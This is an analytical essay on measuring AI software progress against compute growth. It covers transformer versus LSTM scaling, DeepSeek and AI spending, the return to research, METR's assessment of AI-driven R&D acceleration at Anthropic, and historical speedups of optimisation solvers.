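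Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 22,000x software gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. The total of 3,360x leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, though it covers 81% of the gain on a log scale. Better data and better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, could fill much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to 3x for data and 1.68x for tokenizers but leave both out as too uncertain. Including them would bring the total to about 17,000x. Its closeness to 22,000x is only weak confirmation, because 22,000x is itself a naive extrapolation and the ablations give reason not to multiply gains from separate studies.

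If the fitted lines are roughly right, companies of different sizes have experienced different software progress, and one yearly factor cannot describe it for all of them. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer gains about 8x in effective compute for a group training at 10^15 FLOP and more than 1,000x for a company training at 10^22 FLOP.

### The rate depends on the reference method

When gains depend on scale, the growth rate depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. In the paper's first version, the software gain grows 63% a year when the reference is an LSTM. If the reference is instead an ordinary transformer, the same models and training runs give a constant gain of 2x.

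The 2023 figures can be split in the same way. The software gain was 3,360x over the LSTM, but about 9.6x (3.7 × 2.6) over a transformer trained on Kaplan's recipe. The gain over the transformer averages 1.5x a year for the six years from 2017, well below the familiar 3x, though it leaves out improvements in data.

Either reference is valid, and both can give the same forecast of capability. In the worked example, effective compute grows 7.4x a year in LSTM terms but only 4.1x in transformer terms. Both rates correspond to removing 12% of the reducible loss each year, because the transformer's curve is steeper. A forecaster who applies the 7.4x to the transformer's curve counts its steepness twice and predicts a fall of 17% a year. Taking a software factor and a return to compute from different studies causes the same error.

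Published estimates can make this mistake hard to avoid. The 2024 estimate of 3x a year comes from a dataset that mixes recurrent networks and transformers, and it relies on the assumption that one equation fits both. A current transformer is the more useful reference for decisions about the next few years, because no developer is choosing between a transformer and an LSTM.

### Whether progress would stall without more compute

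Forecasts of a slowdown need to know what software would do if compute stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, address this in an appendix. They write the usual model as

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers calculate A as a residual, by dividing capability by compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this model misspecified, meaning that its equation has the wrong form, because past algorithms helped large runs more than small ones.

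To show how much this could matter, they offer a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative model, better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them. Suppose algorithms are at A = 100 and compute is at T = 10, in arbitrary units. The usual model gives a capability of 1,000 and the alternative gives 100. If researchers make algorithms ten times better, the usual model gives 10,000, but the alternative still gives 100. If developers increase compute to 100 instead, both models give 10,000. With compute fixed, capability in the alternative model can never exceed T^2, however good the algorithms become.

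The two models are hard to tell apart in historical data. In the alternative model, capability grows with the square of compute while A is larger than T. If compute grows 4x a year, capability grows 16x, and an analyst who divides capability growth by compute growth records software progress of 4x a year. The usual model would produce the same record if algorithms really were improving 4x a year. The two models differ only when compute growth slows, and training compute has grown throughout the period forecasters have studied.

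Cunningham and colleagues give a reason even scale-dependent progress might continue on fixed compute. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up. A researcher in 2012 had little reason to look for an architecture that helped only at 10^22 FLOP, and couldn't have tested one. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for better ways of using small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, in which people invent ways to use less of a scarce input.

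Ho is more doubtful in his review for Epoch AI. Methods that greatly improved capability at the same training compute would be valuable today, so he takes the failure to find them as a sign that they are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues would reply that researchers had no incentive to look for them. That reply is more convincing for researchers on academic budgets than for frontier companies, which have always had good reason to get more out of a training run of a given size.

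The NanoGPT speedrun offers a little evidence, because its contributors work on fixed hardware. The 1.6x gain that METR credits to ideas invented in the speedrun is about 1.3x a year, so progress continued at a modest rate even after the contributors had caught up with existing research. But a volunteer contest on a very small model is weak evidence of what a large company would achieve if its supply of chips ran out.

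Despite their criticism, Cunningham and colleagues keep the multiplication in their own main forecast. They ask whether AI could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. From the relationship between compute and Epoch AI's capability index, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises their measure of capability by 6.5%, as does a 1% increase in compute. Progress then keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5). Their rough estimate of the recent effect is 9%.

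They acknowledge that if progress depends on scale, the 6.5% applies only to compute. If better algorithms on fixed compute had half that effect, the threshold would double to about 31%, and the recent 9% would fall much further short. Ho reaches a similar view by a different argument. He argues that the progress existing models attribute to research effort may have come from bigger training runs, and he considers runaway acceleration less likely than he did before he reviewed the evidence.

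### From small experiments to the frontier

Cunningham and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that the experiments show scale dependence "conclusively". Gundlach and colleagues fitted their lines only to runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, and Ho reports for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs in the first version of their paper stayed below 10^17. The LSTM's slope is therefore based on about one order of magnitude of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it over at least five more.

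Small changes in slope greatly change the gain over that range. The two gains measured in the first version imply growth of C^0.42, whereas the paper's own figure of 63% a year implies about C^0.34. Between 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, the difference changes the gain by a factor of 2.5. The revision halved the 2023 total from 6,930x to 3,360x, which is another sign of how loose the estimate is. Ho adds that the scale dependence might change with scale, for instance if one of the curves bends above the scales tested.

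Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's advantage is 77x for runs of 2017 size. For comparison, they cite one estimate from larger runs, by Sanderson and colleagues, of 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOP. Both estimates support a larger gain than the 8x at small scale, but the comparison suggests that the extrapolation to 77x may be too high.

Tuning is another weak point, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. They also left out newer LSTM designs. That is reasonable in a history of what developers used, but it means the result describes the LSTMs of about 2017 and not everything a recurrent network could do.

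A better test would be affordable. The $73 nanochat run probably used compute on the order of 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times more than the largest LSTM run in the first version. LSTMs use modern chips less efficiently than transformers, and a fair comparison needs many tuning runs. The test would therefore cost much more than $73, but still little for an AI company. Ho says the experiments were small because the team was short of compute.

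Other research on scaling gives mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and several others that found little difference in slope between architectures. Their own experiment was the main direct test for language when Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026. It is fairly credible that transformers gain more from scale, since the effect appears in both speech and language and within the range Gundlach and colleagues measured, but its size at the frontier is a guess.

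The experiments also leave out much of what developers have improved, including post-training. All the models were trained on the same text, so the comparison does not measure the effect of better data, which might change the slope of the curve as well as shift it. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, whereas current models handle many thousands. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that methods for handling long passages were probably very important and do not appear in the paper's list. He reasons that if the listed changes already explain most of the historical gain, some of them must be slightly overestimated.

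These omissions matter more for recent years. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. If bigger runs were the main source of measured software gains, progress that year should have been slow. He thinks better data explains the improvement more easily, though better data may also help most at large scale.

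The fastest recent estimates, of 6x to 60x a year, are hard to explain by the LSTM's flatter curve because they come mostly from models released since 2023, nearly all of which are transformers. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM adds nothing to a comparison between two transformers. That lead can therefore account for part of the 3x a year measured over 2012 to 2023, which spans the change of architecture, but the higher rates since then need another explanation.

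## DeepSeek and after: spending and efficiency that drive each other

Spending and software also affect each other through company budgets. A cheaper training method changes how much a developer wants to spend on chips, and a bigger budget pays for research into the next one. If these links are strong, a forecaster who expects one factor to slow has to revise the forecasts for the others too.

### The model that was supposed to cut spending

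In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 and reported that the final training run had taken 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million. This excluded earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and did not say at the time what the extra training had cost.

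According to an essay published soon afterwards in Epoch AI's newsletter, V3 used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI did not find this very unusual, since software efficiency that grows 3x a year reduces the compute needed tenfold in about two years. But Llama 3.1 had come out only five months before V3, and in that time the trend would give a reduction of 1.6x. The rest of the reduction probably comes from differences between DeepSeek's and Meta's methods.

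Epoch AI expected AI companies to buy more chips, although many commentators concluded that they would now do more with less and buy fewer. Epoch AI gave two reasons. First, a better method raises the performance a company can expect from its largest training run, which gives it more reason to pay for that run. V3's main innovations, which changed how the network handles attention and shares work among its specialised parts, should keep helping at larger scales than anyone has tried. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps followers catch up. Second, customers buy more AI when it gets cheaper, especially if it can do work they would otherwise pay people to do.

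Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, made a similar point by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Epoch AI doesn't consider the analogy conclusive. In most studies of modern energy use, efficiency lowers overall consumption, and the effect varies from market to market.

The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose better software makes AI of a given quality G times cheaper, and a 1% fall in price raises the amount bought by e%. Then

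spending after / spending before = G^(e − 1)

If the price halves and e, the price elasticity of demand, is 0.5, spending falls by 29%. If e is 1.5, spending rises by 41%. Spending stays the same only if e is 1, so a forecaster who changes the software factor but leaves spending growth alone is assuming that e is 1. Epoch AI frames the question as how easily AI can replace other goods, which gives nearly the same number while AI is a small part of the economy.

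The history of computing suggests that e can change. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of the economy even though chips kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that by then people had bought most of the computing they could use. Spending on AI could follow the same path if AI doesn't advance much beyond chatbots. If AI learns to do most human jobs, companies could spend on it what they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60% of US GDP and all computing hardware about 0.6%, which leaves room for a hundredfold increase.

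Epoch AI's most direct evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms rapidly became more efficient. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors may have had other reasons to spend more.

### Spending after DeepSeek

The predicted cut in spending did not happen. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.45x a year in ordinary dollars, so spending on chips has to grow about 2.3x a year to produce that growth. Epoch AI's slower figure for chip sales, 2.5x a year, implies that spending grows 1.7x a year. At either rate, companies spent far more in 2026 than when DeepSeek published its figures.

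Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, also rose, growing 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the mix of companies. OpenAI has grown 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases.

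More revenue gives AI companies more money for compute, but their compute budgets depend only loosely on revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so budgets depend on what investors expect future models to earn. Local opposition can also prevent companies from building the compute they have money for. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

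These two years fit Epoch AI's argument and count strongly against the opposite one. They still don't determine the value of e, because models also became more useful over the same period, which would have increased demand even if prices had not changed.

### What a research budget buys

Spending in turn improves software by funding experiments. Researchers propose a change to the training method, train models with and without it, and keep the change if it helps. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure left out these experiments, which use most of the computing at a large developer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments, meaning any training that didn't directly shape a public product. Later estimates give similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly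 documented models.

If DeepSeek had the same ratio, the research compute behind V3 would have cost roughly $56 million. That figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a research programme can be expensive even when its final run is cheap. At that ratio, a company that halves the cost of its final run cuts its research and development compute spending by only 5%, and it can easily spend the savings on more experiments.

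It is harder to establish how much software progress depends on this compute. A company short of chips can hire more people instead, but only if researchers can replace experiments with careful thought. Otherwise, the extra staff will spend their time waiting for results. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other, using changes in relative prices. When computing gets cheaper compared with salaries, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should shift its budget heavily towards chips, while one that needs both in fixed proportions can't shift much.

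Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Besides poor data, the main difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. An experiment big enough to guide the design of GPT-3 may be too small to guide the design of a current model. If so, a company could have ten times as many chips as before and still run the same number of useful experiments.

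A company could find out by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The return to research

Even without knowing how staff and chips combine, a forecaster can compare total research input with the progress it produced. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R be research input, the combined quantity of researchers, experiments and AI assistance. A common model in the economics of innovation has

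yearly growth of A = R^λ / A^β

More research speeds progress up, while past success slows it down because researchers find the easy improvements first. Growth can hold steady only if the two effects cancel, which requires λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A). The ratio λ/β is the return to research, so

return to research = growth of A / growth of R

with both growth rates in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues take 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency. They also take 3x a year for research input, since estimates put growth in both staff and computing capacity near that rate. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, meaning that each doubling of research input eventually brings one doubling of efficiency. Davidson's takeoff model uses the same quantity and sets it at 1.25.

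The estimate depends on the software factor. With Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year, the return would be 2.1, and with the 1.6x that Whitfill measured since GPT-2, it would be 0.43. Research input is also uncertain, because it should be an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending, and companies don't publish those shares. The ratio also counts any gains from larger training runs as gains from research.

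An example with round numbers shows how the link affects a forecast. Suppose that each year price-performance improves 1.3x, spending grows 2.7x and software improves 3x. Companies then buy 3.5x as much compute each year, and effective compute grows 10.5x. If spending growth falls to 1.5x, the compute they buy grows only 1.95x.

If purchased compute grows 1.95x a year and software keeps improving 3x a year regardless, effective compute grows 5.9x a year. But software may improve more slowly if research input grows in step with purchased compute. In the past record, software improved 3x a year while purchased compute grew 3.51x, which implies a return of ln 3 / ln 3.51 = 0.875. If that return stays constant, software improves by 1.95^0.875, or about 1.8x a year.

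| Case | Compute purchased, per year | Software factor | Effective compute, per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 3.5x | 3.0x | 10.5x | 130,000-fold |
| Spending slows, software independent | 1.95x | 3.0x | 5.9x | 6,900-fold |
| Spending slows, software linked to it | 1.95x | 1.8x | 3.5x | 520-fold |

A forecast that treats the factors as independent is 13 times too high after five years, because it uses the old software factor even though less research is being done. Multiplying the factors is still correct in every row.

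The software factor would fall to 1.8x gradually, because the company keeps the researchers and chips it already has. If β is 1, so that each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given research input can produce, the factor falls from 3x to 2.2x after one year and 2.0x after two. Hiring might also soften the fall. If salaries were a third of research spending and the company kept growing its staff 3x a year, software would settle at about 2.1x and the total at about 4.1x. A company whose budget was growing only 1.5x a year could hardly keep up that hiring for long.

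### AI as a research input

Until recently, AI systems contributed little to the research that improved them, but that has changed quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This adds a shorter loop, in which better software produces more capable models, which help find better software without new investment in between.

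Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity per point on Epoch AI's capability index, assuming a return to research of 1. They put the recent gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey of technical workers, answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and a twofold gain would be only 4% a point. Productivity at individual tasks also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because experiments still take time and chips.

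The comparison with 15% is uncertain because it depends on how fast software improves. If software improves 10x a year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the recent 9%. The threshold would equal 9% if software improved about 6.5x a year, which is well inside the range of current estimates. But the fastest of those estimates often assume that capability responds weakly to compute, and a weaker response would raise the threshold again. Nobody has estimated all the terms from the same data.

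### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on this loop comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staffing data and about 15 interviews. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November.

According to extracts quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain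 the speedup.

The finding is more striking because its baseline starts in March 2024, about when Epoch AI's index had sped up, so Anthropic's doubling comes on top of most of that earlier acceleration. Few people expected such an acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

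The index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the index's speed squares the yearly multiple for effective compute. If effective compute had been growing 13.5x a year (4.5x from training compute and 3x from software), it would now be growing 182x a year. If training compute were still growing 4.5x, software would have to supply 40x a year. The table applies the same calculation to three of the speed-ups that METR found with different methods, assuming that the industry-wide figures hold for Anthropic.

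| Speed of the index against its old trend | Software factor needed, if it was 3x before | Software factor needed, if it was 10x before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 3.9x | 15x |
| 1.4x | 8.5x | 46x |
| 1.9x | 31x | 310x |

It is hard to believe that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell as much as the larger numbers imply. Part of the improvement probably comes from compute and data that aren't counted as "training compute", such as practice problems written for the kinds of task the index measures.

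Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast put software progress at 1.3x a year, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software has to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the log scale to double the overall rate of progress. The multiple is 2.5 if software previously supplied two thirds of progress, and 3 if it supplied half.

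She then asks how much AI must be helping researchers. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so speeding up software progress 2x to 3x takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more labour, because researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so she settles on about 10x. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That gives her estimate some support, but the 12x figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people can misjudge their own speed. A widely cited 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

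### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers other explanations: a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the speed-up in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

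That attribution is harder to make because spending and efficiency drive each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI quadruples research labour and research compute stays fixed, progress speeds up 2.1x. If the company also quadruples research compute, progress speeds up 4x, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with his conclusion that AI's own share is below half.

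Both percentages could be fair. The company might not have bought the extra chips without AI, so a historian could credit them to AI. A regulator would want to count the chips' contribution to the speed-up separately, because a limit on research compute would remove it. Tadepalli favours such limits for this reason.

The size of the speed-up is also open to doubt. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. Anthropic may have started from an unusually slow pace, so some of its acceleration may be catching up. Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting change depends heavily on models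 that outsiders can't test. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where training is easiest.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the basis for the 80%. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Its judgement deserves some weight, since it saw the data and was free to disagree with the company. It did disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),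 where it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A speed-up caused by AI could still be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose two steps each make up half the cost of training, and AI can improve just one. Making that step ten times cheaper makes training 1.8 times cheaper overall, and even making it free only doubles efficiency. Progress then slows until somebody improves the other step. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as the company supplied more detail, and METR was not confident in its latest view.

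## Optimisation solvers: hardware and algorithm gains multiplied since the 1980s

Researchers who write optimisation software multiplied hardware gains by algorithm gains long before AI forecasters did. An optimisation solver is a program that looks for the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to run an oil refinery. A solver from 2001 still runs, so a researcher can time it against a solver from 2020 on the same problem and the same computer.

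### Three kinds of problem and a standard set

Suppose a workshop earns $500 on each table and $400 on each cabinet. A table takes six hours of work and one sheet of wood, and a cabinet takes four hours and two sheets. The workshop has 24 hours and six sheets. If it makes x tables and y cabinets, it wants to

maximise 500x + 400y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6

This is a linear program because the profit and the limits involve only sums of fixed multiples of the unknowns. The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, for a profit of $2,100. Real linear programs can have millions of unknowns. In the late 1940s, solving a diet-planning problem with 77 unknowns by hand took 120 person-days.

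Half a cabinet can't be sold, however. A mixed-integer program requires some of the unknowns to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Rounding down to one cabinet gives $1,900, but the best whole-number plan is four tables and no cabinets, for $2,000. Solvers find such plans by branching, which here means splitting the problem into a case with at most one cabinet and a case with at least two, and solving each as a linear program. Two or more cabinets can earn at most $1,800, so the solver drops that case once it has found the $2,000 plan. Each case is a node in a search tree, and a hard problem can have hundreds of thousands of nodes.

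Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions, with no profit to maximise. For example, the conditions "a or b", "not a or b" and "not b or c" are all met when b and c are true. If we add "not b or not c", no choice works, because the first two conditions require b to be true whatever a is, and c would then have to be both true and false. Fifty unknowns allow more than 10^15 combinations. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs and software.

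The right answer to each of these problems never changes, so a set of problems from the 1990s is a fixed target, like GPT-2's score, and only the time needed to solve them changes. Researchers use large standard sets, such as the public library MIPLIB for mixed-integer programs, because results vary so much from problem to problem. In tests for the 2010 edition of MIPLIB, the three main commercial solvers were about equally fast on average, but on some problems the fastest was 1,000 times as fast as the slowest.

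### The published products

Robert Bixby, who worked on the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, measured how much faster CPLEX solved linear programs between 1988 and 2004, using the best time from three algorithms for each problem. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports gains of 3,300x from algorithms and 1,600x from machines, which multiply to 5,280,000x. (The line with the total misprints the machine factor as 2,000.) The machine factor looks about right. *Getting Up to Speed* (National Research Council, 2005) reports that processors improved 59% a year over the same period, which compounds to nearly 1,700x, though it describes the overall gain as roughly 1,000-fold.

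The most famous example is a production-planning problem that Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert, described in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel splits this 43-million-fold gain into 1,000x from processors and 43,000x from algorithms (quoted by brianpeiris in *Algorithms Rule Performance*). The 82 years must be an estimate, since nobody could have run the problem for that long. The algorithm factor is 13 times Bixby's average over nearly the same years, so this problem probably improved far more than most. *big problems with big iron*, a 2011 computer-science blog post, repeats the example and concludes that a speed-up is always the product of faster machines and better algorithms.

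*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) is the main source for the years since. It reports a hardware gain of about 20x and algorithmic gains of about 9x for linear programs and 50x for mixed-integer programs. Multiplied together, these give total speedups of about 180x and 1,000x. The table converts all these figures to yearly rates.

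| Study | Machines | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, linear programs, 1988–2004 | 1,600x (1.59x a year) | 3,300x (1.66x) | 5.3 million (2.63x) |
| Grötschel, one linear program, 1988–2003 | 1,000x (1.58x) | 43,000x (2.04x) | 43 million (3.23x) |
| Koch and colleagues, linear programs, about 2001–2020 | 20x (1.16x) | 9x (1.12x) | 180x (1.30x) |
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer programs, about 2001–2020 | 20x (1.16x) | 50x (1.22x) | 1,000x (1.41x) |

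Hardware and algorithm gains both slowed sharply for linear programs. Extending Bixby's 2.63x a year for 16 years from 2004 would have predicted a further five-million-fold gain, but Koch and colleagues measured 180x over about two decades. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard algorithms had hardly improved since 2004. Extending the trend in the mid-1980s would have underestimated progress instead. The general feeling then was that linear-programming software had matured and only machines would improve, but algorithms went on to become 3,300x faster.

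Progress in mixed-integer programming also came in bursts. CPLEX became more than ten times faster in a single release in 1998, after its developers added as many ideas as they could from thirty years of published theory. As in the NanoGPT speedrun, much of the gain in a very fast year came from using existing research.

The hardware rate in the lower rows is also low because Koch and colleagues measured the 20x by running old software, written for one processor core, on a Pentium III and on a 2019-era Intel i7. The new solvers could use all eight of the i7's cores when that was faster, so the algorithm factor includes the benefit of the other seven. That benefit depends on both hardware and software, like the gain from low-precision arithmetic in AI training.

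### Which average, and what to do with unfinished problems

Koch and colleagues list nine mixed-integer problems that they ran with old software on the old machine and new software on the new one. The speed-ups range from 33x to 43,725x. The problem with the largest speed-up took 32 hours before and takes 2.7 seconds now. The arithmetic mean of the nine speed-ups is about 6,840x, the median is 209x, and the geometric mean (the ninth root of their product) is about 565x.

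Solver researchers normally average speed-ups using the geometric mean, since a few extreme problems can't dominate it. If every problem's total speed-up is its hardware gain times its algorithm gain, then the geometric mean of the total is also the product of the geometric means of the two gains. Arithmetic means don't have this property, so a study that used them could correctly report the average hardware gain, algorithm gain and total speed-up, but the two gains might not multiply to the total.

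Problems that the old solvers never finish make the speedup harder to measure than the choice of average does. Koch and colleagues gave each solver 24 hours on a modern computer. The old solvers finished only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems in the test, and the 50x speedup is based on those 105. On the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, none of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems. The new ones solved those 149 in a geometric mean time of 104 seconds, but how long the old solvers would have needed is unknown.

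One common fix counts an unfinished problem as if it had taken exactly the time limit. A more severe one counts it as if it had taken ten or a hundred times the limit. Koch and colleagues applied these rules to the 2017 set.

| Time charged for an unfinished problem | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37x | 335x |
| Ten times the limit | 226x | 1,647x |
| A hundred times the limit | 1,374x | 8,125x |

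Every cell uses the same solvers and problems, but the results work out to between 1.20x and 1.57x a year over twenty years. Koch and colleagues therefore prefer to report the 50x for problems that both generations can solve and to give the number of newly solvable problems separately. That seems right, though the 50x then covers only the easier part of the set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, puts the total speed-up of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s, including hardware, at three to six orders of magnitude. Differences in how studies count could account for much of that range.

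The choice of test problems also affects the measured speedup. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too easy to time accurately. They also left out problems that even the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours, where any progress wouldn't have shown up in the timings. Developers have tuned their solvers heavily on recent editions of MIPLIB, which probably exaggerates the newer solvers' gains. But people tend to write models that the solvers of the day can handle, so the library has too few problems that older solvers couldn't solve.

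### A chain that multiplied 68 into 29,000

In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007, on identical computers with 1,892 real mixed-integer problems and a limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the next, using only problems that at least one of the two had solved, and counted a problem the other hadn't finished as taking the full 30,000 seconds. He multiplied the average gains from each release and got a speedup of more than 29,000x from algorithms alone. Later versions of Gurobi added 16.2x by 2012, which would make about 470,000x in total. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a paper on a statistical method, cites 780,000x for 1991 to 2015.

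Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of those CPLEX versions directly on 1,734 problems and found a geometric mean gain of 67.9x, according to Koch and colleagues. That is 1.3x a year, whereas Bixby's chain gives 1.9x a year for the same two versions.

The difference comes at least partly from dropping problems at each step. A small invented example, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, illustrates how.

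| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Problem B | unfinished | unfinished | 100 s |

From version 1 to version 2, only problem A counts, and the gain is 100x. From version 2 to version 3, problem A gains nothing and problem B gains 100x, so the geometric mean is 10x. Multiplying the two gains gives 100 × 10 = 1,000x. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 100x on both problems, so 100x overall.

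The chained figure is correct if problem B also became 100 times faster to solve between versions 1 and 2, which is possible, though neither version could finish it. Lodi's figure is surely too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of his problems within 30,000 seconds, against 67% for the 2007 version, and the time limit understates how much slower it was on the rest. But the chained figure assumes that gains on the problems counted at each step would also apply to the problems left out, which is very close to the assumption Vladimir Nesov criticised with his fruit farm example.

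Hernandez and Brown, who compared Bixby's series with their own results for AlexNet, thought the time limit made the series conservative because it makes the early solvers look better than they were. That's true of each single comparison, but it doesn't account for the dropped problems. Hernandez and Brown also pointed out that the head of Gurobi had designed the benchmark and had a commercial reason to find large gains. For mixed-integer programming in this period, a forecaster should probably use a range of 1.3x to 1.9x a year for the algorithm rate instead of a single figure.

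### Testing whether the gains multiply

None of these products tests whether the gains multiply. To do that, a researcher has to time all four combinations of old and new solver with old and new machine, and then calculate

interaction ratio = (speed-up from changing both) / (speed-up from the new machine alone × speed-up from the new solver alone)

Suppose the old solver takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine and 100 on the new one, while the new solver takes 200 seconds on the old machine. The new machine alone gives a 10x gain and the new solver alone gives 5x, for a product of 50x. If the new solver takes 20 seconds on the new machine, the total gain is also 50x, so the ratio of the total to the product is 1 and the gains multiply. If it takes 10 seconds, the ratio is 2 and each improvement increases the gain from the other. If it takes 40 seconds, the ratio is 0.5 and the gains partly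 overlap.

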